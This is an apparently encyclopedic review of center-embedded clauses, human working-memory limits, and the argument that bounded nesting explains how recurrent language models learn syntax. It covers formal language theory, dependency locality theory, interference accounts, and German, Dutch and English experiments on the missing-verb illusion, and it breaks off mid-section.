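# Human working memory, limits on nested clauses, and neural language models

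## Nested clauses and the argument from limited memory

Center-embedding is the placing of one clause in the middle of another. The usual rules of English grammar allow speakers to repeat this step without limit, but people can no longer follow the sentence after one or two repetitions. Psychologists and linguists have studied this failure since the early 1960s, mostly to learn about working memory, the small store that keeps information accessible while a person uses it. Computer scientists have since used the same failure to argue that if people never nest clauses deeply, a machine with a modest, fixed memory could process what they say and write. This might help explain why neural networks with fixed memories learned to produce grammatical English.

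The effect is easiest to see in a sentence that grows by one clause at a time:

- The rat died.
- The rat the cat chased died.
- The rat the cat the dog bit chased died.

Most readers can understand "The rat the cat chased died," but few understand "The rat the cat the dog bit chased died" on a first reading, even though it has a definite meaning (a dog bit a cat, the cat chased a rat, and the rat died). George Miller and Noam Chomsky's *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963) separates the description of a language from the description of its users, and it counts such sentences as grammatical.

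The arrangement of the clauses, rather than their number, makes a sentence hard to understand. In *Pronouncing and comprehending center-embedded sentences*, Fodor (2013) compares the notoriously hard "The dog the cat the fox was chasing was scratching was yelping" with an easy paraphrase, "The fox was chasing the cat that was scratching the dog that was yelping". The paraphrase has the same three animals and three events, but it is right-branching, which means that each new clause attaches at the right-hand end, when the clause before it already has its subject, verb and object. A speaker could keep adding animals for a long time and the listener would still be able to follow.

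Left-branching structures, which grow at the beginning, are just as easy to process. The lecture notes *Memory Limits in Sentence Processing* use the phrase "Kim's brother's friend's car", in which each possessor is complete before the next noun arrives. Hardt (2025), in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, gives an example with verb phrases: Colonel Mustard killed Mr Boddy with the candlestick, in the library, without remorse, where each addition modifies everything before it. Only center-embedding requires the reader to leave one clause unfinished, process another, and then return to the first.

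### Nested dependencies and stacks

The reader has to come back to a dependency, a link between two words such as a subject and its verb. In the sentence about the dog, "dog" goes with "bit", "cat" with "chased" and "rat" with "died". These dependencies are nested, meaning that the link from "dog" to "bit" lies wholly inside the one from "cat" to "chased", which lies wholly inside the one from "rat" to "died". A dependency can span many words without much nesting. In "The chef who went to the stores and picked up the onions is exceptional", ten words separate "chef" from "is", but only one clause interrupts the main one and the sentence is easy.

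The verbs arrive in the reverse order of their subjects, so the reader must match the last subject with the first verb. A memory that works this way is called a stack. The last item added is the first removed, as with a pile of plates. Computer scientists call adding an item a push and removing one a pop. A reader who stored the subjects on a stack could process the sentence as follows.

| Word read | Operation | Subjects still waiting |
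|---|---|---|
| rat | push "rat" | rat |
| cat | push "cat" | rat, cat |
| dog | push "dog" | rat, cat, dog |
| bit | pop "dog" | rat, cat |
| chased | pop "cat" | rat |
| died | pop "rat" | none |

Stack depth is the number of unfinished items on the stack at one time, and here it reaches three. The same procedure never has more than one subject waiting on Fodor's right-branching paraphrase. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) calls the stack the fundamental data structure for hierarchical material, since information enters it as a reader moves down through the levels of a sentence and leaves it as the reader moves back up.

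### Finite-state and context-free languages

Formal language theory treats a language as a set of strings and studies how much stack is needed to recognise it. A finite-state language, also called a regular language, is one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. The phrases "the old man", "the old old man", "the old old old man" and so on form such a language. After the first "old", the machine stays in the same state for every further "old", because recognising the phrase doesn't require counting them.

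A context-free language is a set of strings that a machine with an unlimited stack can recognise. Equivalently, it is a set of strings that a context-free grammar can generate. Such a grammar is a finite list of rules, each of which rewrites a single symbol as a sequence of symbols. The standard example is correctly nested brackets, which can be generated by one rule that replaces X with ( X ) X or with nothing. Because X appears in its own replacement, the rule produces (), (()), (())() and every other correctly nested string.

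No finite-state machine can accept every string of balanced brackets and reject every unbalanced one. A machine with 100 states, for example, could be given anywhere from 0 to 100 opening brackets. Those are 101 possible beginnings, so at least two must leave the machine in the same state. From then on it must treat them the same, although they need different numbers of closing brackets. It will therefore accept some unbalanced string or reject some balanced one. *Multilinear Grammar* (2016) describes this limit in psychological terms, stating that a machine for context-free languages in principle requires unrestricted working memory.

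A limit on nesting depth removes the need for a separate stack. If a language has round and square brackets, and never more than two are open at once, the stack has only seven possible contents: empty, (, [, ((, ([, [( and [[. A machine with one state for each of these, and one more for strings that have already broken the rules, can recognise the language. The same is true for any finite limit, although the number of states rises steeply as the limit increases.

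### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network is a neural network that reads one word at a time and carries a fixed-size state forward. In the oldest version, the simple RNN, the state is a list of numbers h, and the network updates it at each word by the rule

hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

where xₜ is a list of numbers that represents the current word, W, U and b are weights that training adjusts, and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a later design, adds gates that control how much of the old state survives each step. In both designs, whatever the network can use about "rat", "cat" and "dog" by the time it reaches "bit" has to be in the state.

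On an actual computer, each of those numbers has limited precision. A state of d numbers with p bits each can take 2 to the power dp different values, an enormous but fixed number. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) point out in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* that such a network can therefore generate only finite-state languages.

This makes the practical record of recurrent networks somewhat puzzling. *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs*, the blog post that accompanies the paper by Hewitt and colleagues, recalls a demonstration by Andrej Karpathy in 2015. Karpathy trained a recurrent network on Wikipedia, one character at a time, and it produced fairly grammatical English and even valid XML, a markup notation in which every opening tag needs its matching closing tag. That looks like work for a stack, and the network has none. (Most large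 language models today are transformers, which look back over all the earlier words instead of compressing them into one state.)

### Counting the nesting

The embedding degree of a sentence is the number of clauses successively center-embedded below the main clause. "The rat died" has degree 0, "The rat the cat chased died" has degree 1, and "The rat the cat the dog bit chased died" has degree 2. At its deepest point, a sentence of degree d has d + 1 subjects whose verbs have not yet appeared, because the main clause has a subject too.

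Only some published "depths" and "levels" follow this convention. Karlsson counts by degree in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses* (2007), and Hardt equates Karlsson's labels C2 and C3 with levels 2 and 3 of a test for language models. The levels of CenterBench, a set of comprehension questions from *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025), are also degrees. For example, "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over" is at level 2 and has three nouns and three verbs.

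Work on brackets measures depth as the maximum number of brackets open at once. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) gives ([])[] as a string of depth 2. If each subject opens a bracket and its verb closes it, the bracket depth is one more than the degree of embedding, so a sentence of degree 2 becomes a string of depth 3. This difference is easy to overlook. Karlsson found a maximal degree of three in written language, and *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) cites this finding for a limit of three open brackets. Hewitt and colleagues likewise report that center-embedding depth rarely exceeds 3 and then work out an example with a bracket limit of 3. Taken literally, a sentence of degree 3 has four subjects awaiting their verbs and needs four open brackets.

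Definitions of degree also differ in what counts as nested. *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (Noji, 2016) also defines degree as one less than stack depth, but includes any phrase longer than one word. "Mary thinks the senator left" has degree 1 by that definition, because the phrase "the senator" has other words on both sides, but degree 0 if only clauses are counted.

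*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses "depth" in another sense, to mean the height of the tree that a grammar assigns to a sentence, counted in steps from the top symbol down to the words. Each additional clause in a right-branching sentence makes the tree taller, even though people don't find such sentences hard. A limit on height therefore rules out long right-branching sentences as well as center-embedded ones, and leaves only finitely many sentences in the language.

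### The argument in six steps

Papers on neural networks tend to give the argument from limited memory in a sentence or two, as the reason for studying a restricted class of languages. Nandakumar and colleagues justify their limit on depth by saying that human working memory keeps deep nesting rare. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* makes the same connection with a "perhaps", while *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* appeals to the rarity alone and leaves memory out. Hewitt and colleagues go further and offer the limit as part of an account of why recurrent networks succeed. Written out in full, the reasoning runs:

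1. Working memory is small.
2. So people cannot process deep center-embedding.
3. So deep nesting is absent from language as people use it.
4. So a stack of bounded depth suffices to process that language.
5. A recurrent network can hold a bounded stack cheaply.
6. So the bound explains why recurrent language models handle syntax well.

The steps belong to different disciplines, and evidence for one of them is seldom evidence for the next.

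Step 1 requires laboratory measurements of how much people can keep in mind for a short time. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) cites two descriptions of the results. One is a store of about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as a unit, and the other is a continuous resource that all the items share. Since these experiments typically use digits, colours or word lists, the argument also requires a way to convert their units into unfinished clauses.

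The evidence for step 2 has to come from comprehension experiments. Researchers present sentences of different degree, keep length and vocabulary as constant as they can, and measure reading times or ask who did what to whom. Because of the word "so" in step 2, the experiments must also trace the failure to memory and exclude other causes. Fodor, for instance, attributes the failure to prosody, the rhythm and phrasing that readers impose on a sentence even when they read silently.

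Step 3 is a claim about what people produce, so only counts in large collections of text and speech can support it. Karlsson's study analyses 119 genuine examples of multiple center-embedding from seven European languages. Such counts can show that deep nesting is rare, but not that memory is the reason. Comparing writing with speech gives evidence about the cause because, as *Multilinear Grammar* observes, paper and screens extend a person's working memory and allow more time.

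Step 4 needs a proof instead of data. The proof must specify a parser, which is a procedure that works out the structure of a sentence, and show how its stack grows with embedding degree. The choice of parser matters because some parsers also accumulate unfinished items on right-branching sentences, so a limit on center-embedding would not limit their stacks. Noji proves the required relation for one kind, the left-corner parser.

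Step 5 is also mathematical. Proving the "can hold" part requires explicit weights that make a recurrent network behave like a bounded stack, and proving the "cheaply" part requires calculating the size of the network's state. Hewitt and colleagues do both, and the size of their state grows only in proportion to the depth limit times the logarithm of the number of bracket types. As the blog post stresses, such a proof establishes what networks can do, but not what they learn.

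For step 6, the researcher therefore has to test trained models. The most common test uses agreement between subject and verb. In "The students enrolled in the program submit a final project", an example from Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), the singular noun "program", called an attractor, stands next to the verb and can lead to the error "submits". The experimenter checks whether the model gives the correct verb form the higher probability. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes a nested version, in which the experimenter compares "was" with "were" after "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised", then varies the embedding degree and whether each noun is singular or plural.

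High scores on such tests would support the claim that recurrent models handle syntax well, but showing that the bound explains their success requires evidence about how they do it. According to the blog post, a recurrent network could imitate a stack or collect statistics about which words tend to follow which. The two strategies may give the same answers on ordinary sentences. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the network's state or use sentences in which familiar word combinations suggest the wrong answer. CenterBench uses the second method on newer language models. It pairs each plausible sentence with an implausible one of identical structure in which, for example, a mailman seats a waiter and the waiter delivers the mail.

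## Why nested clauses overload working memory

Miller and Chomsky's 1963 explanation was that one clause interrupts another of the same kind. *A Computational Model of Syntactic Processing* describes this as a rule that a processor busy with a constituent (a group of words that behaves as a unit, such as a clause) of type X cannot stop to process another constituent of type X. Read strictly, the rule is too strong, because most people understand "The rat the cat chased died", in which one clause interrupts another. The rule therefore has to allow one interruption and forbid two, and it is hard to see any reason for that limit except that it fits the data.

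In 1964, Miller and Stephen Isard tested how well people recalled sentences with different numbers of embedded clauses, compared with right-branching equivalents. Larkin and Burns (1977), in *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure*, report that recall dropped sharply when sentences went from one embedded clause to two. They add that comprehension drops in a similar way when people paraphrase such sentences or judge their grammaticality.

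A drop in comprehension at degree 2 is consistent with Miller and Chomsky's account, but listeners could fail there for different reasons. They might run out of room for unfinished clauses, the verbs might come too long after their subjects, or listeners might remember all the subjects but mix them up.

### Room for unfinished clauses

The idea of a storage limit goes back to Victor Yngve's 1960 work on how speakers produce sentences. Someone who has read "The rat the cat" expects two verbs, and each expectation takes up working memory until its verb arrives. When working memory is full, the reader loses an expectation and can no longer parse the sentence.

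The best-known estimate of memory capacity dates from 1956, when Miller, in *The Magical Number Seven*, put the span of immediate memory at about seven items. One bit of information decides between two equally likely alternatives, two bits decide among four, and so on, but memory span depends very little on how many bits each item carries. People remember roughly as many words as digits, although a word carries far more information. Miller therefore measured span in chunks instead of bits. Nelson Cowan's 2001 estimate is lower, at about four chunks, and applies when people can't rehearse or regroup the material.

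Neither a limit of four items nor one of seven explains the difficulty of nested clauses. A sentence of degree 2 has three subjects without verbs at its deepest point, which should fit within either limit. *Magical Number Seven Plus or Minus Two*, a study of Japanese and English, describes a much smaller limit that Richard Lewis proposed and called the "magical number two or three". Under this proposal, English allows a main clause and one center-embedded clause, while Japanese allows a main clause and two. But the study also counts Japanese phrases whose modified word has not yet appeared, and this count supports Miller's seven plus or minus two. The limit evidently depends on what is counted, so researchers need to choose a unit before they can test it.

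Chunking makes the conversion harder still. *Synaptic Theory of Chunking in Working Memory* (2024) presents a model in which people store items in chunks, and chunks within larger chunks, up to an absolute limit on perfect retrieval. It tests the model against an experiment by Miller and Selfridge, who asked people to recall strings of words that resembled English to varying degrees. In the most English-like strings, each word fitted a long run of the words before it. People recalled a larger share of these strings than of the more random ones, and a smaller share of longer strings. Repetitions of the experiment in Danish and Hindi showed similar trends.

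Center-embedding seems to prevent chunking just when the reader needs it. In a right-branching sentence, the reader can group each clause into a chunk as soon as it ends. In "The rat the cat the dog", no clause has ended, and the three nouns don't form a phrase. If that is right, the relevant limit is how many unconnected items the reader can hold, which may well be fewer than they can hold in ordinary prose.

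### Gibson's two costs

Edward Gibson's dependency locality theory (1998, revised 2000) distinguishes the effort of expecting words from the effort of connecting them. The effort of expecting words is called storage cost. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox, 2026) defines it as the number of syntactic heads the reader still needs to complete the sentence grammatically. Here, a head is either a verb or a gap, the silent position in a relative clause that "who" or "which" fills. In "the nanny who the agency sent", the gap comes after "sent", because the agency sent the nanny.

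Integration cost is the effort of connecting a new word to an earlier one. The earlier word loses activation while the reader processes the words in between, so the reader has to reactivate it. Warren and Gibson (2002), in *The influence of referential processing on sentence complexity*, measure this effort by counting the new discourse referents introduced since the earlier word. A discourse referent is a person, thing or event that the reader has to keep track of. Nouns usually introduce people and things, and verbs introduce events. If the new word is a verb, the count includes it.

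Their example is a sentence of degree 2 about a nanny whom all the children adored. It begins "The nanny who the agency which the neighbors recommended sent was adored". In the table, each noun and its article count as one step. When a verb has two links, the first number is for the link to its subject and the second is for the link to its gap.

| Words read | Heads still needed | Cost of each link | Cost with "you" for "the neighbors" |
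|---|---|---|---|
| The nanny | 1 | | |
| who | 3 | | |
| the agency | 3 | | |
| which | 5 | | |
| the neighbors | 5 | | |
| recommended | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
| sent | 1 | 3 + 4 | 2 + 3 |
| was adored | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Storage cost reaches its peak of five at "the neighbors", where the reader still needs three verbs and two gaps. Kajikawa and colleagues find the same peak for a similar sentence about a reporter, a senator and Mary, but the cost never exceeds one in its right-branching version.

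Integration cost peaks later, at "sent". After "the agency", which is the subject of "sent", the reader meets three new referents: the neighbors, the recommending and the sending. Linking "sent" to its subject therefore has an integration cost of 3. The reader must also link the gap after "sent" to "who", and because the agency comes between them too, that link has a cost of 4. The links in the whole sentence have costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. By the same rule, the costs run from 1 to 3 in a sentence of degree 1 and from 1 to 7 in a sentence of degree 3. The highest total at any single verb is 3 at degree 1, 7 at degree 2 and 11 at degree 3.

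The last column shows the effect of replacing "the neighbors" with "you". Every conversation has a speaker and a listener, so "I" and "you" introduce nobody new. Each link that crosses the innermost subject therefore counts for one unit less, and the peak at "sent" falls from 7 to 5. The storage column does not change, because a reader who has reached "you" still needs three verbs and two gaps. A stack would also hold three subjects in either version. So if the pronoun makes the sentence easier, simply counting unfinished clauses cannot explain why.

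Readers do find such sentences easier. Thomas Bever noticed in the 1970s that people accept "The reporter who everyone that I met trusts said the president won't resign yet", although it has the same structure as the sentence about the nanny. With three full noun phrases, as in "The reporter who the editor that the lawyer met trusts said...", the links at "trusts" come to 3 and 4. In Bever's sentence "I" adds nothing, so they come to 2 and 3. If "everyone" also adds nothing, because it doesn't refer to a particular new person, they come to 2 and 2.

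Warren and Gibson asked forty English speakers to rate doubly nested sentences such as "The student who the professor who I collaborated with had advised copied the article" from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard). The innermost subject was "I" or "you" in one version and "they", "Jen" or "the scientist" in the others. People rated the version with "I" or "you" easier than each of the others, which did not differ reliably from one another. Since "Jen" is about as short as "you", length is an unlikely explanation. The "they" referred to nobody mentioned in the sentence, so readers had to invent someone.

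A second experiment, with sixty participants, used six kinds of noun phrase. In the nested sentences, difficulty tended to rise from pronouns to names to descriptions such as "a reporter", which are the least accessible to the reader. The right-branching versions showed no reliable trend. No comparison between "I" or "you" and another kind of phrase reached significance, so the evidence supports only the overall trend. Because of this trend, Warren and Gibson preferred to give each noun phrase a graded processing load rather than the zero or one used in the table.

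Evidence for integration cost from reading times is mixed. Grodner and Gibson (2005) had people read unambiguous English sentences at their own pace, and found that difficulty depended heavily on how much material separated a word from the words it connects to. But Kajikawa and colleagues cite studies of ordinary texts that found no effect of distance, or even faster reading over longer distances. Controlled experiments in English, Japanese, Slovenian and Spanish support storage cost, and in one study of Japanese texts it predicted reading times better than integration cost did. Researchers usually explain the slowing by saying that storage and integration draw on the same pool of resources, so a reader who is storing a lot has less left for connecting words. This makes the two costs hard to separate. In *Syntax*, Gibson (2025) still attributes many effects in reading and brain activity to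 the cost of connecting distant words.

### Mixing up the nouns

A reader who reaches a verb has to find its subject among the nouns in memory, and may retrieve the wrong one. The more features the nouns share, the more likely this is, an effect called similarity-based interference. Lewis proposed an account of this kind in 1996, and in 2005 he and Shravan Vasishth used it to build a computer model of parsing. At each verb, the model searches memory for a noun with suitable features. All the nouns with those features compete, which makes retrieving the right one slower and less reliable. "Rat", "cat" and "dog" are all singular animals and all subjects, so they are very easy to confuse.

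On this account, even a sentence with two clauses may be hard to understand. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested sentences like "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", which has degree 1 but two similar nouns. Participants saw one word every half second and then had five seconds to answer a question such as "Did the barber climb the mountain?" They answered 36.9 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 32.3 per cent for sentences of degree 2, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat".

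Those percentages are not quite comparable, because the question about the barber takes a yes or no, while the one about the student ("Who did the student like?") asks for a name, and the experimenters counted late answers as wrong. Even so, hurried readers can evidently fail to understand a sentence with just one embedding if its nouns are easy to confuse. The result for degree 2 is also hard to explain by integration cost alone. The questions were about the innermost clause, whose links have the lowest integration cost in the sentence, yet readers still failed two times in three. They may have understood that clause and then lost it while struggling with the last two verbs.

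Similarity offers another explanation of the reporter sentence, and Bever himself favoured it. "The reporter", "everyone" and "I" are three different kinds of noun phrase, so a reader should have little trouble telling them apart. Warren and Gibson devised a test that kept the mixture constant. They took two descriptions and one "everyone" and moved "everyone" from place to place:

- **Outermost subject:** Everyone who the journalist who the photographer met liked was at the party.
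- **Middle subject:** The photographer who everyone who the journalist met liked was at the party.
- **Innermost subject:** The journalist who the photographer who everyone met liked was at the party.

Participants found the last of the three easiest, though its advantage over the second was less certain than its advantage over the first. If only the mixture of noun phrases mattered, all three would be equally hard. Four links cross the innermost subject, two cross the middle one and none cross the outermost, so a noun phrase that is easy to process saves the most effort as the innermost subject.

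This rules out Bever's version, in which the reader compares the whole set of subjects. It is weaker evidence against Lewis and Vasishth's version, in which nouns compete at particular verbs, because moving "everyone" changes which nouns compete at each verb. The earlier ratings are harder to explain with any similarity account. "Jen" is a different kind of noun phrase from "the student" and "the professor", but it helped readers no more than "the scientist" did.

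### Training and written aids

People might also fail because they have rarely seen the construction and do not know the rule. Craun and Freedle (1969) note in *Observations With Self-Embedded Sentences Using Written Aids NICHD* that participants typically reject sentences beyond degree 1 as ungrammatical and often cannot work out what they mean. If not knowing the rule were the only problem, teaching it should enable people to understand these sentences.

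Practice mostly doesn't remove the difficulty of nested clauses. Larkin and Burns cite a 1967 experiment by Walter Stolz in which people who had learned the pattern understood the sentences only a little better. In 1974, Blaubergs and Braine taught participants the structure before testing them with questions on nested and right-branching sentences. After training, participants did worse on the nested sentences only when there were three or more subject–object phrases. Training therefore seems to bring people up to the normal level on shorter sentences but not on longer ones. In Larkin and Burns's own experiment, participants had twelve practice trials and then showed no discernible improvement over sixty scored trials.

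In a study by Freedle and Craun (1970), extra rehearsal time and written aids helped somewhat with nested clauses, as one would expect if memory is the main limit. But prediction-based accounts attribute much of the difficulty to what people have learned to expect, and a training session is very short compared with a lifetime of reading.

### Nested verbs in German, crossed verbs in Dutch

German and Dutch make it possible to change the order of the dependencies while keeping the meaning the same. Both languages can put several verbs together at the end of a clause. To report that Hans has seen Peter help the children swim, they use these orders, word for word:

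- German: Hans has Peter the children swim help seen.
- Dutch: Hans has Peter the children see help swim.

The German verbs come in the reverse order of their nouns, so the dependencies are nested. The Dutch verbs come in the same order as their nouns, so the dependencies cross. A stack suits the German order, but the Dutch order needs something more like a queue, in which the first item in is the first out. Context-free grammars can't handle the Dutch order either. In the worst case, exact parsing with the richer grammars that can handle it takes time proportional to at least the fifth power of the sentence's length, compared with the cube for context-free grammars. If people parsed with a plain stack, Dutch speakers should have more difficulty than German speakers.

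Emmon Bach, Colin Brown and William Marslen-Wilson found the opposite in 1986. According to Yadav, Frank and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting processing complexity of nested and cross-serial dependencies*, speakers of each language listened to recorded sentences with one to four verbs and rated their difficulty on a nine-point scale. Each sentence had a right-branching paraphrase so that the experimenters could subtract the difficulty caused by its meaning. After this adjustment, Dutch listeners found their sentences easier and answered more questions correctly, and the gap between the languages widened with more verbs.

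The order of the verbs mattered much less than their number. Bader (2018), in *The Limited Role of Number of Nested Syntactic Dependencies*, reports that going from one verb to two made little difference. A third verb worsened ratings by about three points and a fourth by another two, whereas crossed orders were rated about 0.4 of a point better than nested ones on average. Clusters of three verbs were hard in both languages.

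Yadav and colleagues repeated the comparison online with written sentences, testing forty speakers of each language in their first experiment. Participants rated each sentence on a slider from "very easy" to "very hard" and then chose the one true statement out of four. German speakers disagree about the form of the last verb in such clusters, and a form that sounds wrong could lower the German ratings regardless of nesting. The researchers therefore first asked 45 other Germans which form they preferred for each verb. Crossing was again easier, but the difficulty appeared in different places than in 1986.

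Locality explains the direction of the effect. According to Yadav and colleagues, the longest dependency in a three-verb sentence spans six words in German and four in Dutch, because German puts the first noun's verb at the very end. Aravind Joshi reached a similar explanation in 1990 using a parser whose stack can also handle crossing dependencies. The parser has to store items for longer in German than in Dutch. Difficulty therefore seems to depend on how long items are stored as well as how many are stored at once.

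### A ceiling or a gradual rise

If working memory can hold only a fixed number of unfinished clauses, people should understand sentences up to that limit, whatever the words are, and fail beyond it. Dependency locality theory predicts that difficulty increases a little with each clause, and interference theory predicts that it increases faster for some nouns than for others.

To look for the limit on nesting without using sentences, Larkin and Burns had three groups of students listen to lists and pair the first item with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on inwards, as a listener must pair nested subjects and verbs. One group heard digits, another heard letters followed by digits, and the third heard nouns followed by verbs. A fourth group of students heard real nested sentences and restated them as simple ones. The percentages below are twice the number of correct pairs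 divided by the number of items recalled.

| Material | Degree 1 (2 pairs) | Degree 2 (3 pairs) | Degree 3 (4 pairs) | Degree 4 (5 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95 | 84 | 72 | 57 |
| Letters and digits | 91 | 78 | 61 | 51 |
| Nouns and verbs | 89 | 62 | 51 | 47 |
| Sentences | 87 | 55 | 52 | 51 |

Larkin and Burns found that participants did no worse on sentences with nested clauses than on lists of nouns and verbs, and conclude that an overloaded short-term memory is enough to explain the difficulty. Participants generally remembered the words in short lists but forgot which nouns went with which verbs. Even with one level of nesting, they misinterpreted nearly 15 per cent of the sentences.

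Larkin and Burns also conclude that memory does not fail suddenly between degree 1 and degree 2. The digit scores support this, falling by between 11 and 15 points at each step. The evidence for sentences is weaker, because scores drop by 32 points from degree 1 to degree 2 and then hardly change. Participants averaged 1.25 correct pairs at degree 2 and 1.09 at degree 3, close to the average of one correct pair that random pairing gives for a list of any length. Scores this close to chance cannot distinguish a sudden limit from a steep decline. The case for a gradual decline in sentences rests on the lack of a significant difference among the four materials in how fast performance fell.

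Bader's experiments with German give better evidence against a simple limit on the number of dependencies. De Vries and colleagues proposed in 2011 that people struggle with three or more nested or crossed dependencies. Bader compared sentences that had three nested dependencies in a single three-verb cluster with sentences that had four, spread over two clauses with two verbs each. Readers found the sentences with four as acceptable as control sentences with only two, but found those with three only marginally acceptable. Combining three verbs in one cluster appears to be difficult in itself. Bader also cites a Japanese reading study in which adding a noun that depends on the same upcoming verb raised the number of unfinished dependencies from three to four and made people read faster.

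Two further experiments by Bader compared the effects of the two memory demands in Gibson's theory, storage and integration. When one sentence required less storage and another less integration, storage affected acceptability more. When storage was equal, at degree 2, longer links still made the sentences less acceptable. Bader concludes that several factors jointly limit center-embedding.

Kajikawa and colleagues measure storage in bits rather than in whole units. They hide an earlier word from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and calculate how much its predictions for the rest of the sentence change. The load at that point is the sum of these changes for all the earlier words. Over thirty pairs of sentences, the total averaged 303 bits for degree 2, about a fifth more than the 251 bits for the right-branching versions. In a corpus of some 13,000 sentences, the measure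 correlated only moderately with Gibson's storage cost (r = 0.34). It improved predictions of reading times in English, and Gibson's count did not account for most of what it explained. Miller found that memory span depends little on bits per item, which is a reason for caution about using bits as the unit. A measure like this also has no natural point at which comprehension should stop.

Later steps in the argument from limited memory need a definite number for the depth of the stack. A cap would provide that number, but if difficulty is graded, somebody has to choose a cutoff, and the cutoff won't correspond to embedding degree. By Warren and Gibson's count, a limit of 6 units at any one verb would allow the sentence about the nanny with "you" in it and exclude the same sentence with "the neighbors", although both have degree 2 and leave three subjects on the stack.

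## Whether the missing-verb illusion comes from memory or from experience

English speakers often fail to notice when a sentence of degree 2 lacks one of its three verbs. Janet Fodor first remarked on this, and Lyn Frazier described it in print in 1985. In 1999 Gibson and Thomas tested it with pairs such as:

- The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired admitted met Jack.
- The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack.

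In the first sentence, a clinic hired a nurse, the nurse admitted a patient and the patient met Jack. The second leaves out "admitted", so "the nurse" has no verb and the sentence is ungrammatical.

Gibson and Thomas used a questionnaire. Participants rated sentences without the first or the last verb phrase as more complex than complete ones, but sentences without the middle verb phrase came out about the same as complete ones. The conditions were generous. Hardt notes that participants first went through seven practice examples with a discussion of possible scores, and that they could reread a sentence although the instructions told them not to. (GPT-4 judged such sentences no better than chance until its prompt contained ten examples.)

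Morten Christiansen ran a version of the experiment, later published with Maryellen MacDonald, in which people could not reread. They saw one word at a time, decided after each word whether the sentence was still grammatical, and rated the whole sentence at the end. They rated the sentences with the missing verb as better than the complete ones. Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2010) point out in *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension* that the two kinds of sentence were the same length, so people were not simply preferring the shorter one.

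Gibson and Thomas explained the illusion by forgetting. At "the clinic" the reader is waiting for three verbs and two gaps, as in the sentence about the nanny. In Gibson and Thomas's scheme, an expectation becomes more expensive with every new person or thing that appears while the reader holds it. The nurse and the clinic have both appeared since the reader began to expect "admitted", so that verb and its gap cost 2 units each. Only the clinic has appeared since the reader began to expect "hired", so that verb and its gap cost 1 unit each. The main verb is free by assumption. The total is 6 units, and if this is more than the reader can hold, the most expensive expectation goes, which is the one for the middle verb. (Storage cost in dependency locality theory does not grow in this way, so that theory has to explain the illusion through integration cost instead.)

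### The same sentences in German and Dutch

The memory explanation is not specific to English. French speakers also prefer the version with the missing verb, which fits a general limit on memory. Vasishth and colleagues looked for the same effect in German. They measured reading times because ratings only show what people think after they finish a sentence.

In the first experiment, 49 students in Michigan pressed a key to reveal each word of sentences like "The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice", with or without "hurt". A reader who has forgotten that a middle verb is needed will find one verb too many in the complete sentence, and should slow down at the last verb or just after it. The students spent about a third longer on the word after "supervised" when the sentence was complete. The effect also appeared when other words separated the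 verbs, and in an eye-tracking experiment that measured how long people spent rereading.

German students in Potsdam did the opposite, reading the last verb about 14 per cent more slowly when the middle verb was missing, as expected if they were still waiting for it. A second German group showed the same reversal at that verb in an eye-tracking experiment. But readers who expected the right number of verbs did not always understand the sentence. On complete sentences, the two groups answered 65 and 69 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would give 50.

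German requires a comma at each end of a relative clause, so a reader could notice the missing verb by keeping track of commas. To check this, Vasishth and colleagues added commas to the English sentences and tested 50 more readers in Michigan. They then changed every relative pronoun to "who", which suits commas better in English, and tested 41 readers in Dundee. The illusion appeared both times. These results don't fully rule out the comma explanation, since English readers have little practice in using commas to predict verbs.

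Dutch is a better test because, like German, it puts verbs at the end of relative clauses, but it doesn't require the commas. In *Cross-Linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses*, Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth (2016) gave Dutch students Dutch sentences without commas. They also gave German and Dutch students English sentences such as "The mother who the daughter who the sister found frightened greeted the grandmother", followed by a short phrase. Each word appeared at the centre of the screen, so participants could not see how much of the sentence remained.

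| Readers' first language | Language of the sentences | Version they read more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | complete |
| German | German | missing a verb |
| Dutch | Dutch | missing a verb |
| German | English | complete |
| Dutch | English | complete |

The Dutch result in the third row is the least secure. It comes from 24 readers, and even at the word where the effect was clearest, its 95 per cent interval just includes zero. The Dutch sentences also differed in meaning from the English ones. Dutch readers strongly prefer to take the noun before a relative clause as the clause's subject, so the experimenters wrote sentences in which the mother frightened the daughter and the daughter found the sister. Such clauses are generally easier than ones where the first noun is the object. Frank and colleagues reply that readers of both languages have the same number of nouns to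 store and verbs to expect at each point, and that extra adverbs made the Dutch sentences longer. This answers the objection about memory load, but the Dutch clauses may still have been easier because they were of a more common type.

### Why a fixed capacity does not fit

A limit on a reader's memory capacity should not change with the language they are reading. If a Dutch student can't keep track of three expected verbs in English, the same student should also fail to do so in Dutch.

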